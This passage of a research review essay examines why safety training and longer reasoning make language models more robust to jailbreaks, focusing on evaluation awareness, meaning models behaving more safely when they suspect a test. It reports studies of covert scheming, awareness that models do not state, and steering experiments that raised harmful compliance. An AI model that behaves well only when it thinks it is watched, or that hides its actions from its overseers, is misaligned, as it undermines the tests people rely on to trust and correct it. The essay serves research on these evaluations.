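| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. That is a real improvement, but an attacker willing to try 23 times would still expect to succeed. The three middle levels hardly differ, and each average is based on only 20 successes, so small differences mean little.

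According to Zaremba and colleagues, a safe response requires a set of safety rules and a model that has learned them, can separate instructions from other text, and can apply the rules to an unfamiliar case. Their experiments show that longer thinking helps a model apply the rules. The model still has to learn them from its training or its prompt, so longer thinking can't replace safety training.

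Later work on open models supports this view. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, thinking added the most protection to models that were already robust, and model size did not explain the pattern. If that holds generally, a developer can't estimate the effects of training and thinking separately and add them together, because how much thinking helps depends on the training.

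Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also became more robust when they produced longer reasoning. But the effect reversed when the attacker could access the reasoning, probably because a longer chain of thought is more likely to contain harmful material, even if the final answer is safe. A company that shows users the full reasoning may therefore lose the benefit.

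Reasoning should help most where the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this with harmful aims that a model could recognise only by combining information scattered through a long text. With more reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b responded safely more often and overlooked the harmful aim less often. The larger gpt-oss-120b improved most when the information was hardest to combine. But each increase in reasoning helped less than the one before, and some unsafe answers remained at the highest reasoning setting.

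Part of the apparent effect of safety training could still come from trained models reasoning for longer. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues counts against this, because training examples with short reasoning worked about as well as one of the versions with long reasoning. A direct test would compare a trained and an untrained model that use the same amount of reasoning.

### Recognising a test

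If evaluation awareness explains the gains, a model should behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. There was a hint of this in OpenAI's trait experiment, where the gains were smaller on prompts from real users. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined the question more directly in an anti-scheming study published in September 2025. They used deliberative alignment to reduce covert behaviour, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for.

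In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says his team looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, such as a remark that the task might be a test. Some of the anti-scheming training at least doubled the frequency of such remarks, even though the team had removed examples containing them from the training data. The better results could therefore be due to the training's intended effect on behaviour or to the increase in awareness.

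To separate the effect of training from that of the model's awareness of being tested, the researchers edited the model's reasoning and let it continue. Covert behaviour increased when they deleted remarks about a test and decreased when they inserted such remarks from another transcript. Hobbhahn calls the changes statistically clear but says that awareness does not explain everything. He suggests that the model may have several goals at once, or that deleting the words may not remove all of the awareness. He doesn't estimate how much of the improvement awareness explains.

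Safety training isn't the only cause of such remarks. In a separate OpenAI model being trained to be more capable, they rose from 2% of cases early in reinforcement learning to 20.6% later.

Later work allows a rough estimate of how much the remarks could distort a test. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) is a study of open models by Goodfire, a company that investigates how models work internally, and the UK AI Security Institute. According to a summary in the LessWrong post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of responses and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often in those responses. Even if the highest figures occurred together, the remarks would raise the overall refusal rate by only

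0.06 × 18 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

If remarks appear in 20.6% of responses, the same 18-point difference would add 3.7 points. Many of the training methods covered so far lowered attack success by 20 points or more, so stated awareness can't explain most of those gains. The estimate leaves out awareness that the model doesn't mention.

It may also overstate the effect, because some requests make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model that thinks the user is testing its abilities from one that thinks the user is testing its boundaries. The paper reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance was 24 to 46 points higher when it thought the test was about ability. Yet the model's remarks about being tested seem to have had little effect of their own on refusals. In the closest comparison, which used only continuations with no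 further mention of a test, keeping a remark about boundaries raised refusals by 3.9 points. Keeping one about ability raised them by 0.8 points, which chance could explain.

It is also odd to count remarks about boundaries against a model, because someone attempting a jailbreak is testing the model's boundaries. A model that notices this has recognised the manipulation, and it could do the same with a real attacker. Such remarks are mainly a concern if the model refuses because it expects its answer to be graded.

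Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested by steering, or pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction. Hobbhahn cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased misaligned behaviour. Other models have not followed this pattern consistently. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering three open models towards awareness made them carry out more harmful hypothetical tasks. On tasks with real data, the effect varied by model, and steering Qwen3 away from awareness doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out.

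Steering may also affect refusal directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons, individual units of the network, in QwQ-32B whose activity differed between sentences about a test and the rest of the reasoning. When they held those neurons at their ordinary level of activity, remarks about tests almost disappeared, and refusals of harmful requests also fell.

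Refusals fell even on questions where the model made no such remark with or without the change, so the loss of those remarks can't have caused this drop. Holding 30,000 of these neurons steady lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

The researchers then repeated the change but left intact the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. This let them estimate where the overall drop in refusals came from:

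| Possible cause | Share of the drop |
|---|---|
| Missing remarks about a test | 4% to 10% |
| Direct loss of the signal that promotes refusal | 48% to 57% |
| Unstated awareness or other internal changes | 39% to 47% |

About half of the drop therefore came from weakening refusal itself, through neurons that also help the model recognise tests. An earlier steering experiment that made a model both less aware and less safe could also have weakened refusal directly, so awareness may matter less than its results suggest. The estimate for missing remarks is also statistically compatible with zero. But Feng and colleagues made this calculation for only one model, and it applies to the drop they caused artificially, not to the share of ordinary refusals that depend on awareness.

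Unstated awareness of being tested is the hardest part to rule out. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still showed a difference of 7% between test-like and ordinary tasks, and a smaller one showed a difference of 65.3%. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't responding to one. The result doesn't show that commercial models behave this way, because the researchers trained these models to do so.

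Openly mentioning a test can have a larger effect. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) added one sentence to a scenario, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start a war fell by 13.4 points on a 100-point scale, and it fell in all 20 models. However, the sentence also mentions human values, so the models may have taken it partly as an instruction to consider them. Telling the models that they were being tested for something unrelated would help to separate the effect of mentioning a test from the effect of mentioning values.

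The remarks may also come partly from the examples a model learns to imitate. The LessWrong post traced them through the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages. They appeared in about 1.2% of chains of thought at the end of pretraining and were much more common after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 had written the training responses for that stage, and 21% of its responses to the safety prompts the author checked already contained such remarks. Later reinforcement learning increased the rate by about half on average. Feng and colleagues also found an increase at that stage, using different tests. Because some of the remarks may have been copied, a rising rate is a poor measure of how much a model's good behaviour depends on being watched.

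### Better recognition of harm as a weakness

*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 30 open models, those better at recognising harmful content were also more vulnerable to one kind of jailbreak (a correlation of 0.80). But this may be because newer and more capable models are better at both recognising harm and following an attacker's instructions. The experiments that directly changed models' ability to recognise harm covered only four models of up to 8 billion parameters, and mostly changed it by a few points. These results therefore don't show that safety training in general makes models more vulnerable.
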